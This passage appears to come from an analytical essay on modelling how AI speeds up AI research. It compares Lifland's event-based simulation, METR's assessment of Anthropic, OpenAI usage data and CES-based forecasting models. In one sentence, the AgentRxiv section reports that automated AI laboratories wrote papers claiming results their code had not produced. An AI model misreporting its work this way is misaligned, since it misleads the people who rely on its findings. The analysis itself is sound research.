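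Halstead, one of the three forecasters, took the omission as a warning that other slow steps might be missing too. Real AI research has many more stages than the model, and they affect one another. In a randomly chosen quarter of his simulations, he therefore required at least six months between an AI that can replace a company's software engineers and one at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive work. Both the six months and the quarter are judgement calls. He also capped many of the longest takeoffs, because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips. Lifland adjusted his forecast towards a faster takeoff for similar reasons.

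Progress turned out to be faster than the revised model had suggested. In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's report that AI was already making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it had been historically. Even their most aggressive August forecast had put the chance of at least that much acceleration by November below 4%. They reached no firm conclusion about why. Adding the training delay had corrected a real omission but moved the model further from what METR later reported, so some other part of the model was probably too slow, by more than the omission had made the model too fast.

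## Where do the input numbers come from?

To run Lifland's program, a modeller needs to know how long each stage of an experiment takes a team, how long the run takes, and how many experiments can run at once. The modeller also needs a speedup for each stage at each level of AI capability, and a payoff for every experiment in the pool. No AI company seems to have published a full set of these numbers, so the modeller has to piece them together from surveys, usage data, interviews and a few experiments, most of which had other purposes.

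### How long the stages take

The best breakdown of how computing researchers spend their time comes from *Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 31 doctoral students in computer systems at one US university. They spent 21.5% of their time designing algorithms and 20.1% evaluating them. They spent the rest defining the problem, building a framework to test solutions in, and writing the paper.

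If AI did the first two jobs instantly and nothing else changed, the students could finish at most 1/(1 − 0.416) = 1.7 times as many projects. The survey doesn't support much more than that, partly because it gives shares of time and the program needs weeks. Cheng and colleagues say only that a project can take many weeks or months. Their evaluation stage also combines implementing a solution, running it, and comparing the result with a baseline, which the program treats separately. Four weeks of evaluation could be mostly programming, which faster coding would shorten a lot, or mostly waiting for a machine, which it would hardly shorten.

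Systems research, which covers areas such as networks and databases, overlaps somewhat with the work of a frontier AI company. For example, Cheng and colleagues had an AI search for better algorithms for problems that included spreading the parts of a large language model evenly across processors. But systems researchers can often test an idea in a simulator, which can be orders of magnitude faster than the real system. Each of the AI's searches took a few hours and cost no more than several tens of dollars. A company with a new training method usually has to train at least a small model to test it, so the students' figures probably understate how much time a company spends on runs. The figures also include time spent writing papers, which a company's researchers can often skip.

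For AI research itself, there are lists of stages but no durations. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into choosing ideas, designing experiments (which includes coding and preparing data), running them and analysing the results. Lifland's stages are nearly the same, except that in his model, teams choose their experiments instantly. Chan and colleagues want companies to track how researchers spend their hours, and outside groups to build time-tracking software for this.

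OpenAI published something close in its September 2026 report, which sorts the output of its coding agents (AI systems that write and run code on their own) into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, output had grown in every phase, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the total. These figures measure the amount of text agents produce, not hours of human work, and a researcher could spend a whole afternoon planning without using an agent.

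*AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) reports how long simple AI researchers took to complete whole projects. AI agents wrote 120 short papers on ways to prompt a language model to solve mathematics problems. A paper took 1.36 hours on average, but the quickest took about five minutes and the slowest almost 12 hours. If these times are lognormal, the ratio of 137 between the longest and shortest suggests a *σ* of about ln(137)/(2 × 2.57) = 0.96, where 2.57 is the average largest value in 120 draws from a standard normal distribution. The earlier example of runtimes assumed 0.8. An estimate from two extreme values is unreliable, but the spread does support Lifland's choice of a distribution with a long upper tail. The average of 1.36 hours should not be used to estimate project durations at a company that trains large models.

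### Success rates, shares and speedups

Companies mostly publish success rates and shares of work instead of task speedups.

OpenAI's second report, from November 2026, estimates how often its agents finish a research task with no human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), from August 1 to October 18 the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models. Success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so better delegation could explain part of the rise.

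To get from a success rate to a speedup, you need to know what happens around the agent's work. Suppose a researcher would need *h* hours for a task, spends *c* hours writing the instructions and checking the result, and does the whole task by hand if the agent fails. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, the speedup is:

*h* / (*c* + (1 − *p*)*h*)

The table applies this to a 3-hour task. The length and the values of *c* are invented.

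| Success rate | Speedup if *c* = 0 | Speedup if *c* = 0.5 hours | Speedup if *c* = 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 46% | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 79% | 4.8 | 2.7 | 1.8 |

A 25% success rate could thus mean that agents help slightly or that they slow people down. With half an hour of instructions and checking, the doubling from 23% to 46% would raise the speedup only from 1.07 to 1.4. The formula slightly understates the speedup, because a failed attempt often produces something useful. But a successful attempt may need more of the researcher's time than a single check at the end. In the six months before its September report, OpenAI found that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

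A modeller also can't apply these rates to the tasks researchers keep for themselves, since those are presumably the ones they expect agents to get wrong.

The monitoring factor, the number that shortens runs in Lifland's program, depends on how much sooner runs end when an agent watches them. The 79% for run monitoring doesn't determine this factor, because if few runs went wrong, an agent could catch every fault and still barely shorten the average run.

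Estimates of the share of work done by AI have similar problems. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explains that the estimate weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on ratings by Claude. Claude counts as leading a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision. If that 26% of the work took people no time and the rest took as long as before, the speedup would be 1/0.74, or about 1.35. The true speedup could be higher, because Claude also helps with tasks it doesn't lead. It could also be lower, because people must supervise the work and some of it may not have been done at all without Claude.

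The share of code written by AI is even less informative. Chan and colleagues cite Alphabet's figure that AI generates 50% of new code at Google. An AI that wrote the same functions at twice the length would raise that percentage without saving any more time. Programmers also spend many hours deciding what to write and working out why it fails, and a count of lines doesn't measure those hours.

Lifland's program is structured so that a team does one piece of work at a time and AI makes it quicker, but usage figures from OpenAI suggest that much of the gain there may come from doing several pieces of work at once. The Rundown AI reports that agents at OpenAI ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October, and that more than two thirds of researchers had average daily peaks of at least four agents at once.

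In the running example, AI that makes the team 4 times as fast helps more than four agents that each work at a person's pace. The faster team completes one experiment a week, 4 times its original rate. With the four agents, every experiment still takes 6 weeks from start to finish, so with at most three under way the team can complete only one every 2 weeks, twice the original rate. To complete one a week, it would need six under way, including those at the run stage, and it would still wait 6 weeks to learn anything from each one.

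### Asking people how much faster they are

Surveys ask researchers directly how much AI speeds up their work. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, reports that OpenAI also surveyed 251 participants, who estimated that they worked about 1.9 times as efficiently with AI at the same quality, with the largest gains in coding. Nobody timed their work, and because they had signed up for the plan, they probably liked AI more than most scientists do. Few of them do work like that of a frontier lab. On average, the scientists in the wider study asked the AI to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests.

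OpenAI asked 101 people in its own survey what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents. The median answer was either 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing. If the median respondent would find the headcount trade exactly fair, 60% of the team with agents would get as much done as the whole team without them. Agents would then multiply output by 1/0.6 ≈ 1.7 if output is proportional to headcount, and by less if extra people bring diminishing returns. The trade was hypothetical. Still, this multiplier is much lower than the usage figures might suggest, since agents were putting in several workdays for each one a researcher worked.

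Neither survey gives separate numbers for designing and analysing experiments, and most other evidence on design is anecdotal. Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed still criticised the agents' research judgement. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but thought OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights about pretraining for the later model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

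In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI's speedup of research as a whole was significant but still below 2-fold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the same report in which Anthropic was less certain. Its central estimate was just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

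### What METR measured

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most careful attempt so far to measure AI's overall effect on the pace of research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment took eleven weeks, ending on October 29, 2026, and the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff. METR's staff interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that they also reviewed employee surveys.

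The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score for how capable a model is. From October 2025, Anthropic's scores grew 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested two possible reasons for the difference, that the earlier figures for Anthropic may be too low or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

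METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Its estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration is much weaker. There was no comparison group, such as a similar company without AI, and METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

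METR's figure is also hard to use as an input, because it measures how fast the models improved, which a simulation should produce as an output. Lifland and colleagues took METR's report to mean that AI makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. If half of progress comes from growth in computing and AI doesn't affect that half, algorithmic progress must be about 2.4 times as fast. In the running example, instant software design and programming would only double throughput, so AI would also have to speed up experiment design or analysis, or make each experiment more valuable. METR's figure is consistent with any of these. It also covers well-specified tasks, and capabilities that are harder to score may have improved at a different rate.

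### How much computing matters

Much of the evidence on computing consists of opinions given before 2026, when AI agents were far weaker. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes interviews in March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. They imagined their company had replaced each employee with 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, giving 900 times as much thinking in total. In this scenario, computing for experiments and training would keep growing at its usual rate, with enough extra to run the copies.

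The interviewers first asked how much faster the copies would have finished a real project that had lasted at least a month. They then asked how long the copies would need to make 3, 10 or 30 years of normal progress. The researchers' estimates of the overall speedup ranged from 2 to 20.

Most of the researchers thought the time experiments take to run would be the main limit. One said that their experiments already had to queue for computing power, so more thinking wouldn't help enormously. But researchers with very fast coders could run many more small experiments, because most of the work in those is writing the code. Large experiments would gain less, partly because teams find most bugs in smaller tests first. It was unclear whether many small experiments can replace a large one. One researcher pointed out that learning from human feedback might do nothing for GPT-2, although it works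 well on GPT-3 and GPT-4.

They disagreed about how much waste there was to remove. One thought companies already used their processors about as well as they could. Another expected large gains from better coordination, because executives are bottlenecks for information and parts of a company may work on projects of doubtful value.

In the running example, even a very large task speedup multiplies throughput by at most *K* × *s*/*r*, which is 12/*r* with the runtime *r* in weeks. This limit is 2 for runs of 6 weeks and 20 for runs of about 4 days. So two researchers who disagreed only about how long a typical run takes could give answers at opposite ends of the interviewees' range.

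The interviews covered only five people, all from the interviewers' professional networks, so the sample is small and biased. Forethought considers them most representative of researchers who expect fairly quick progress. They also match the description of the five employees whose survey Kokotajlo and Lifland used for their 24-fold estimate, and Lifland gave feedback on the interview write-up. The interviews and the survey are probably the same evidence, so a modeller shouldn't count them as two sources.

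The other opinion is Kokotajlo and Lifland's poll-based guess that research would go at 40% of its usual pace with a tenth of the computing. Lifland's program can't use this figure directly, but a modeller could lengthen the runs by hand. In the running example, if each run had a tenth of the processors and took ten times as long, it would last 20 weeks. With three experiments under way, the team would complete one every 8 weeks instead of every 4, which is half its usual pace. This is close to the 40% guess, but only by luck, because the example's numbers are invented. Without AI, ten times more computing would not help this team, since its own working time is the bottleneck. Real researchers with more computing would probably run bigger or better experiments, which the example doesn't allow.

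Data from 2026 are less direct but come from real behaviour. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026. This figure would be ideal for calibrating a model of throughput if the company's report separated the effect of AI from that of computing, which also grew a lot over the same period.

On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure research environments, which created something like an experiment in reallocating processors. Over the following week, the number of processors it allotted to reinforcement learning on models of Astra's class fell by 59.2%. The allotment to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. Researchers evidently had other runs waiting that could use the processors. This fits Kokotajlo and Lifland's assumption that an AI company's processors are rarely idle, and it counts against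 a model in which each team has a fixed allowance. These figures don't show whether the replacement experiments were as useful as the ones they displaced.

### Three laboratories against one

Lifland's ten teams never duplicate each other's work. *AgentRxiv* is one of the few experiments that compare parallel research with a single line of research on the same problem. Schmidgall and Moor set up automated laboratories in which AI agents read the literature, plan and run an experiment, and write a paper. The agents ran on o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, and looked for prompting methods that would improve a weaker model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The weaker model's score started at 70.2%.

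One laboratory working alone reached 78.2% after 40 papers. Schmidgall and Moor then ran three laboratories at once. Each wrote 40 papers and could read the others' papers as soon as they came out.

| | One laboratory | Three laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Papers written | 40 | 120 |
| Best score | 78.2% | 79.8% |
| Papers needed to reach 76.2% | 23 | 7 |
| Running time | 50.6 hours | 42.4 to 64.0 hours each |
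| Total cost | $92 | $280 |

The count of seven papers seems to be per laboratory. If so, the three laboratories had written about 21 papers in total, close to the 23 that one laboratory needed. They would have reached 76.2% about three times as fast with almost no wasted effort, as Lifland's program assumes.

The comparison was less favourable by the end, when the three parallel laboratories had produced three times as many papers as a single laboratory, at three times the cost, for a best score only 1.6 percentage points higher, or eight more problems out of 500. Some of that gain may be luck, because the best of 120 noisy scores tends to be higher than the best of 40. Averages are a fairer comparison, and the three parallel laboratories averaged 78.7%, against 77.4% for three other laboratories that worked alone. Schmidgall and Moor say the parallel laboratories sometimes pursued overlapping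 ideas, but they don't count how often. Even without duplication, diminishing returns could explain much of why the final gain was small, since a single laboratory would also have found the later points harder to get.

When Schmidgall and Moor stopped a laboratory from reading earlier papers by the agents, its best score levelled off at just under 74% after about ten papers. The later gains had depended on refining and combining earlier methods. Lifland's pool doesn't represent this dependence, because every experiment has a fixed payoff from the start, whatever the teams have already found.

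All of this concerns experiments on prompts, which need little compute, and the laboratories didn't compete for scarce processors. The laboratories were also unreliable. Some papers reported results that their code hadn't produced, so people had to check the programs and their output by hand.

### The gain from one experiment

Published results provide little evidence of what a typical experiment is worth. One of the algorithms that the AI found for Cheng and colleagues rebalances a language model's work across processors 5 times as fast as the best earlier method. But if rebalancing took 1% of the model's computing (an invented share), the model as a whole would become only 0.8% more efficient. Published results also leave out the failures, which a pool of experiments must include.

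In practice, a modeller infers the average gain per experiment from past progress. If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor *G* in a year and the company completes *n* experiments, the average logarithmic gain per experiment must be ln(*G*)/*n*. With a tripling in a year (another invented number) and the 130 experiments of the running example, the gain is 0.0085. If the modeller also counts small test runs as experiments, bringing the total to 1,300, the gain is 0.00085, and the model reproduces past growth equally well.

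This method gives only the average, but the spread matters too. One of Forethought's interviewees thought the value of experiments follows a power law, which has an even longer upper tail than the lognormal distributions in Lifland's program. In that case, a few exceptional experiments would account for most progress, and luck and research taste would matter more than the program implies.

### Measured numbers, opinions and guesses

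| Input | Best evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Serial time for each stage | Time shares reported by 31 students in another field | Guess |
| Runtime and running limit | No published figures from AI companies | Guess |
| Task speedups with today's AI | OpenAI's success rates; staff and scientists' own estimates | Success rates measured; speedups mostly opinion |
| Task speedups with future AI | None | Guess |
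| Monitoring factor | OpenAI's 79% success rate at monitoring runs | Guess |
| Effect of more or less computing | Informal polls and five interviews | Opinion, from before 2026 |
| Effect of parallel teams | *AgentRxiv* | Measured, but only for cheap experiments |
| Gain per experiment | Past progress divided by an assumed number of experiments | Guess, fitted to history |
| Research taste | A poll of eight people; *TasteVal* | Opinion for people; measured for AI |

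The guessed inputs matter most once AI is fast, because the long-run growth rate then depends on the number of teams, the gain per experiment, the running limit and the runtime. Nobody has published a measurement of any of these four that a modeller could use directly. Better data on today's task speedups would improve the model's forecast for the next few months but would not change its long-run growth rate.

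## How do the results compare with models built on smooth equations?

Most forecasts of AI research calculate its pace with a production function, a formula whose inputs are labour (thinking and coding, by people or by AI) and computing. A small increase in either input immediately makes research a little faster. These models don't simulate experiments, so they leave out the time spent waiting for runs to finish.

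### The usual formula

The standard choice is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, or CES:

*X* = (*α* × *C*^*ρ* + (1 − *α*) × *L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

*X* is the pace of research, *C* is computing and *L* is labour. All three are measured relative to today, so they start at 1. The weight *α*, between 0 and 1, sets how much computing matters at the start. If *α* is 0.75, 1% more computing initially speeds research up by 0.75%, and 1% more labour speeds it up by 0.25%.

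The substitution parameter *ρ* sets how well one input can replace the other. If *ρ* is 1, the two inputs add up, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of computing. If *ρ* is 0, the formula becomes *C*^*α* × *L*^(1−*α*), which economists call Cobb-Douglas. Each doubling of labour then speeds research up by the same modest factor, with no upper limit. If *ρ* is below 0, the inputs are complements, and extra labour alone can speed research up by at most a factor of *α*^(1/*ρ*).

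Small changes in *ρ* change this ceiling a lot. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, gives both inputs equal weight and gets a ceiling of about 6 if *ρ* is −0.4, 32 if it is −0.2 and 1,024 if it is −0.1. Economists' estimates for other industries run from about −1.2 to −0.15. Davidson gives these estimates little weight, partly because they often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about 2-fold, whereas AI could raise research labour by many orders of magnitude. He also finds a ceiling below 10 implausible because abundant labour could improve experiments in so many ways. He thinks *ρ* is most likely between −0.2 and 0.

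The weight matters as much as *ρ*, and Davidson's equal weights are an assumption. A commenter on his post imagined a world with today's computing but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks at a tenth of normal speed. If Bob assumed equal weights and a *ρ* of −0.4, he would conclude that billions of superintelligent colleagues could make research only a few times faster. Today's companies already exceed Bob's pace by far more than that, so equal weights can't be right for both his world and ours. Choosing the weights for ours requires an estimate of which input is scarcer now.

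### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's main forecasting model puts a CES function inside a longer chain of equations. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduced it in December 2025. At each moment the model makes these calculations:

1. **Coding labour.** As effective compute rises, AI can do more coding tasks and gets better at those it already does. A CES function with a *ρ* of −2 combines the tasks, so the slowest ones hold back the total.
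2. **Serial coding labour.** The model raises coding labour to the power 0.5, because people or AIs working in parallel add less than their numbers suggest. A hundred times as much coding labour counts as 10 times.
3. **Experiment throughput.** A second CES function, with a *ρ* of −0.155, combines serial coding labour with the computing available for experiments. Computing also has diminishing returns, with an exponent of 0.65, so 10 times as much counts as 4.5 times.
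4. **Research effort.** This is throughput multiplied by the average research taste of the company's researchers, human and AI.
5. **Algorithmic efficiency.** If this is *S*, it grows at a rate of *S*^(1−*β*) × research effort.
6. **Effective compute.** This is training compute multiplied by *S*, and it feeds back into the first and fourth steps.

Throughput in this model is an index of how much experimental work gets done, not a count of experiments.

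The exponent *β* sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. The proportional growth rate of *S* is research effort divided by *S*^*β*, so each time efficiency doubles, the company needs 2^*β* times as much effort to maintain the same growth rate. Lifland's event model has no such term, so growth in the running example settles at 0.30 a week unless teams use up the good experiments. With a *β* of 0.5 (an invented value) and research effort held at the level that produces 0.30 a week in the event model, growth would fall to 0.03 a week once algorithms were 100 times as efficient.

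In the model, human research taste is lognormally distributed, and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median. That implies a spread of about 0.42, close to the 0.39 calculated earlier from the poll of eight researchers. AI's taste rises with effective compute, and AI replaces any researcher it surpasses. Average taste therefore rises slowly at first, then quickly once AI has better taste than most of the staff.

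Suppose AI has taken over all the research, taste is the only thing improving, and taste grows in proportion to *S*^*m*. Growth in efficiency is then proportional to *S*^(*m*−*β*), so it rises over time, producing an explosion, only if *m* is greater than *β*. With Lifland's parameters, *m* exceeded *β* in 38% of simulations. In the median case, with only taste improving, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last.

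In the new model, an AI that can do all the coding arrived 3 to 5 years later than in the AI 2027 model. The largest part of the change, about 2 years, came from a smaller effect of AI on research before that point. Counting the computing that experiments need, which the older model left out, added about 1 year.

Most later changes did not alter the throughput equation. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) revised data and parameter estimates, and Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues added two ways to predict that date, one based on how much AI speeds up coding and the other on AI companies' revenue. The original version relied on the length of the coding tasks AI can complete. They also added the training delay discussed earlier. Lifland raised his estimate of the gap in taste between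 the median and top researchers from 3.7-fold to 4-fold. He also raised by about a tenth his estimate of how fast AI's taste improves.

### The same ceiling, different paths

In the running example, a faster team can raise throughput to at most 6 times its original rate. The CES function has the same ceiling with a *ρ* of −0.155 if *α* is 6^(−0.155), or 0.758. If serial labour rises 30-fold and computing stays fixed, the function gives:

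(0.758 + 0.242 × 30^(−0.155))^(−1/0.155) ≈ 2.0

The queue in the running example gives 5.6. The table compares the two at other speeds and also includes the queue with random durations and a CES function with a much lower *ρ*.

| Increase in serial labour | Queue, fixed durations | Queue, random durations | CES, *ρ* = −1.5 | CES, *ρ* = −0.155 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
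| 5 | 4.3 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| 30 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 6.0 | 6.1 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

In the queue with fixed durations, the bottleneck switches abruptly from the team to the runs at a 4-fold speedup. In the smooth function, computing has about three quarters of the weight and holds research back from the start, so doubling labour adds only 18%. The queue reaches half its ceiling when the team works 3 times as fast, whereas the smooth function needs about 800 times the labour to reach half of its own.

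More computing has the opposite effect. Ten times as much computing triples throughput in the smooth function, after the 0.65 exponent is applied. In the running example, it doesn't increase the team's throughput without AI, because the team's own time is the bottleneck.

The gap comes mainly from how easily labour can replace computing in each model, rather than from the CES formula. Teams in the event model can't replace computing with labour at all, because they can't redesign their experiments. The fourth column shows that a CES function with a *ρ* of −1.5 stays within about 5% of the queue with random durations throughout. A team that does one experiment at a time fits a CES function exactly, with a *ρ* of −1 and an *α* of 1/3, because the time per experiment is just working time plus runtime.

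A real company is probably somewhere in between. Its researchers can redesign experiments, and some teams are short of processors while others are short of time. The combined curve for such teams is more gradual than the curve for any one of them.

A ceiling of 6 is also lower than the AI Futures Model's developers would choose. Their 90% interval for the research speedup from unlimited coding labour was 2 to 201 times, with a geometric midpoint of about 20. With a ceiling of 20 and the same *ρ*, 30 times the serial labour gives 2.9 times the throughput, still only about half of what the queue gives with its much lower ceiling. With a tenth of the computing, research would run at 38% of its usual pace, close to the 40% that Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed from informal polls. This match isn't independent support, because the developers set these parameters from opinions about such cases.

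METR's report allows a rough test of the smooth function. If AI makes Anthropic's algorithmic progress 2.4 times as fast, as estimated earlier, the function requires about 15 times the serial labour with a ceiling of 20, and about 120 times with a ceiling of 6. In August, Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI made coding only twice as fast. Labour may help more at first than the smooth function allows, which would favour a model closer to the queue. But AI may also have improved the choice of experiments, or METR's estimate may be too high.

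### What companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily computing can replace researchers from what AI companies buy. When computing gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace researchers with processors will buy a lot more computing per employee. The strength of this response is the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which equals 1/(1 − *ρ*). Labour and computing are substitutes if *σ* is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. *σ* is 0.87 in the AI Futures Model and 0.40 in the CES function that matches the queue.

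The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek in various years from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations in all. Whitfill and Wu made two estimates:

- If the input is the total amount of research computing, *σ* is 2.58. When computing halves in price relative to wages, a company uses about 6 times as much of it per employee.
- If the input is the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models, *σ* is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that labour is useless without more experiments.

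The estimates differ because computing became much cheaper relative to the cost of a researcher, but the largest models grew so fast that a full-sized experiment became more expensive by the same measure.

In Whitfill and Wu's theory, if computing is fixed and *σ* is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so growth can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. They think this is fairly implausible. The event model with an undepleted pool is on the boundary of this condition, because ideas there get neither easier nor harder to find.

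Neither estimate is reliable enough to set *ρ*. The companies didn't publish their research computing, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of their training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-sized experiments constant, and Whitfill and Wu warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Their headcounts also mix researchers with other staff, and some of their wage data comes from job postings and salary websites.

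The event model's fixed runtimes are closer to the second version, in which each experiment needs a set amount of computing. Davidson objects that companies may be able to learn what they need from smaller and smaller experiments. He also points out that the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, because training runs have grown faster than the supply of computing. If those experiments were the bottleneck, he argues, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

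### Two simpler simulations

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, written by Thomas Kwa in February 2026, cuts the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters to 8. Kwa wanted something easier to understand and less sensitive to its assumptions. In the AI Futures Model, changing only the parameter for how the length of coding tasks grows could move the date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049.

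Kwa's model doesn't represent research taste separately. AI does a fraction *f* of the research tasks, and people spend all their time on the rest, so human labour on each remaining task rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*). Labour and computing combine in a Cobb-Douglas function. As effective compute rises, *f* approaches 1 but never reaches it.

Kwa's result depends less on labour than its title suggests. In the middle of Kwa's parameter ranges, labour has an exponent of about 0.21 and computing about 0.69. Automating 99% of the work lets people put 100 times as much labour into each remaining task, but multiplies research output by only 100^0.21, or 2.6. Ten times as much computing multiplies it by 4.9. In the median simulation, automation passes 99% in 2032, and in most simulations research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. Computing, which grows throughout, contributes more to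 this increase than labour does.

Kwa asked Lifland why he hadn't used Cobb-Douglas too, since the plausible range for *ρ* in the AI Futures Model includes 0, with a median of about −0.15. Lifland thought it implausible that unlimited computing with the same staff would bring unlimited progress. Kwa found this less implausible, and argued that the choice hardly matters because the ratio of labour to computing changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period. One of the AI Futures Model's makers answered that this isn't true of their model, in which AI can eventually do all the coding.

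Forethought's simulation starts later. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, assume that AI has just replaced every researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Computing then stays fixed. Better algorithms supply more AI labour, which improves the algorithms further, again through a Cobb-Douglas function. Three numbers drive the results:

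- **The initial speedup.** Software progress immediately goes 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8.
- **The returns to research, *r*.** Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below. The range is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- **The distance to the limit.** Algorithms can become between a million and 10^16 times as efficient before no further improvement is possible.

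Davidson and Houlden find a roughly 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress at recent rates would fit into one year, and a roughly 20% chance that at least ten years would. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and consider the distance to the limit especially uncertain.

An event model could help most with estimating the initial speedup, because Davidson and Houlden had to choose it from surveys and rough calculations. In the running example, even infinitely fast researchers can't reach Davidson and Houlden's median speedup of 8 without shorter runs, a higher running limit or better experiments. An event model with measured runtimes would show which of these changes a company needed and how large they would have to be.

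### Choosing between them

Equations are much easier to fit and explore than event models. Kwa built and wrote up his model in about 15 hours, and could then vary each parameter in turn to see which ones moved the date. After METR's report in November 2026, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated histories in which AI was already speeding progress up 1.7-fold. The median date in these for an AI that makes human researchers obsolete was February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold speedup in May, the date moved later. A modeller could filter an event model in the same way, but its durations, payoffs and running limits leave many more combinations to search, and there is no data for most of them.

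The two approaches also differ in how fast research gets harder. In the earlier shrinking-pool example, the gain per experiment fell from 0.02 to 0.0075 over 650 experiments, while algorithms became roughly 1,700 times as efficient. That is equivalent to a *β* of about 0.13, whereas METR uses values from 0.3 to 1. If each experiment brought half the gain, the equivalent *β* would double to 0.26, still below that range. The pool may therefore make research get harder too slowly, which is easier to see from *β* than from the list of experiments.

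An event model is better for finding where time is spent. It can show results waiting for a busy team, or a fast team waiting for its runs. It can also estimate the effect of a specific change, such as allowing each team a fourth concurrent run. A CES function has no parameter for that limit, so a modeller would have to guess how the change would affect *ρ* or *α*.

Research taste is an example of how extra detail complicates a model. The AI Futures Model averages taste across a company's researchers, and Kwa suspected that this undervalues the very best, who can set the direction for everyone else. Suppose the top 0.3% have 3.7 times the taste of the rest. Their advantage raises the average by only 0.8%. But if they directed half the company's experiments, the average taste behind an experiment would be 2.35 times that of the rest. One of the model's makers replied that using a different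 kind of average would be a small change, but that a more faithful treatment would need a computing budget for each human and AI researcher, which would be pretty complicated.

Such budgets fit easily into an event model because each team already chooses its own experiments. Adding them to Lifland's version would require a rule for dividing processors among teams and data on how companies divide them.

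A modeller could also use the two together. They would run the event model at a range of task speedups, fit a CES function to the results, like the one with a *ρ* of −1.5, and use it in a larger model that also covers training compute and the growing difficulty of research. This would replace a guess about *ρ* with guesses about runtimes and running limits, which a company could check against its own records. However, the fitted function would keep only the average pace, so the larger model would count progress from the first day, even though no result arrives until week 7 in the running example.

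## What happens when AI output must wait for human review?

In Lifland's model, a result improves the company's algorithms as soon as a team has analysed it, without anyone checking the code or the conclusions first. Real companies do check, and people at OpenAI still judge which results to pursue. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks. At Anthropic, human review of code has already become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

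Unlike an experiment's runtime, the wait for a reviewer depends on how much other work is already in line. A two-week experiment takes two weeks however many others the company runs.

### Why waits grow so steeply

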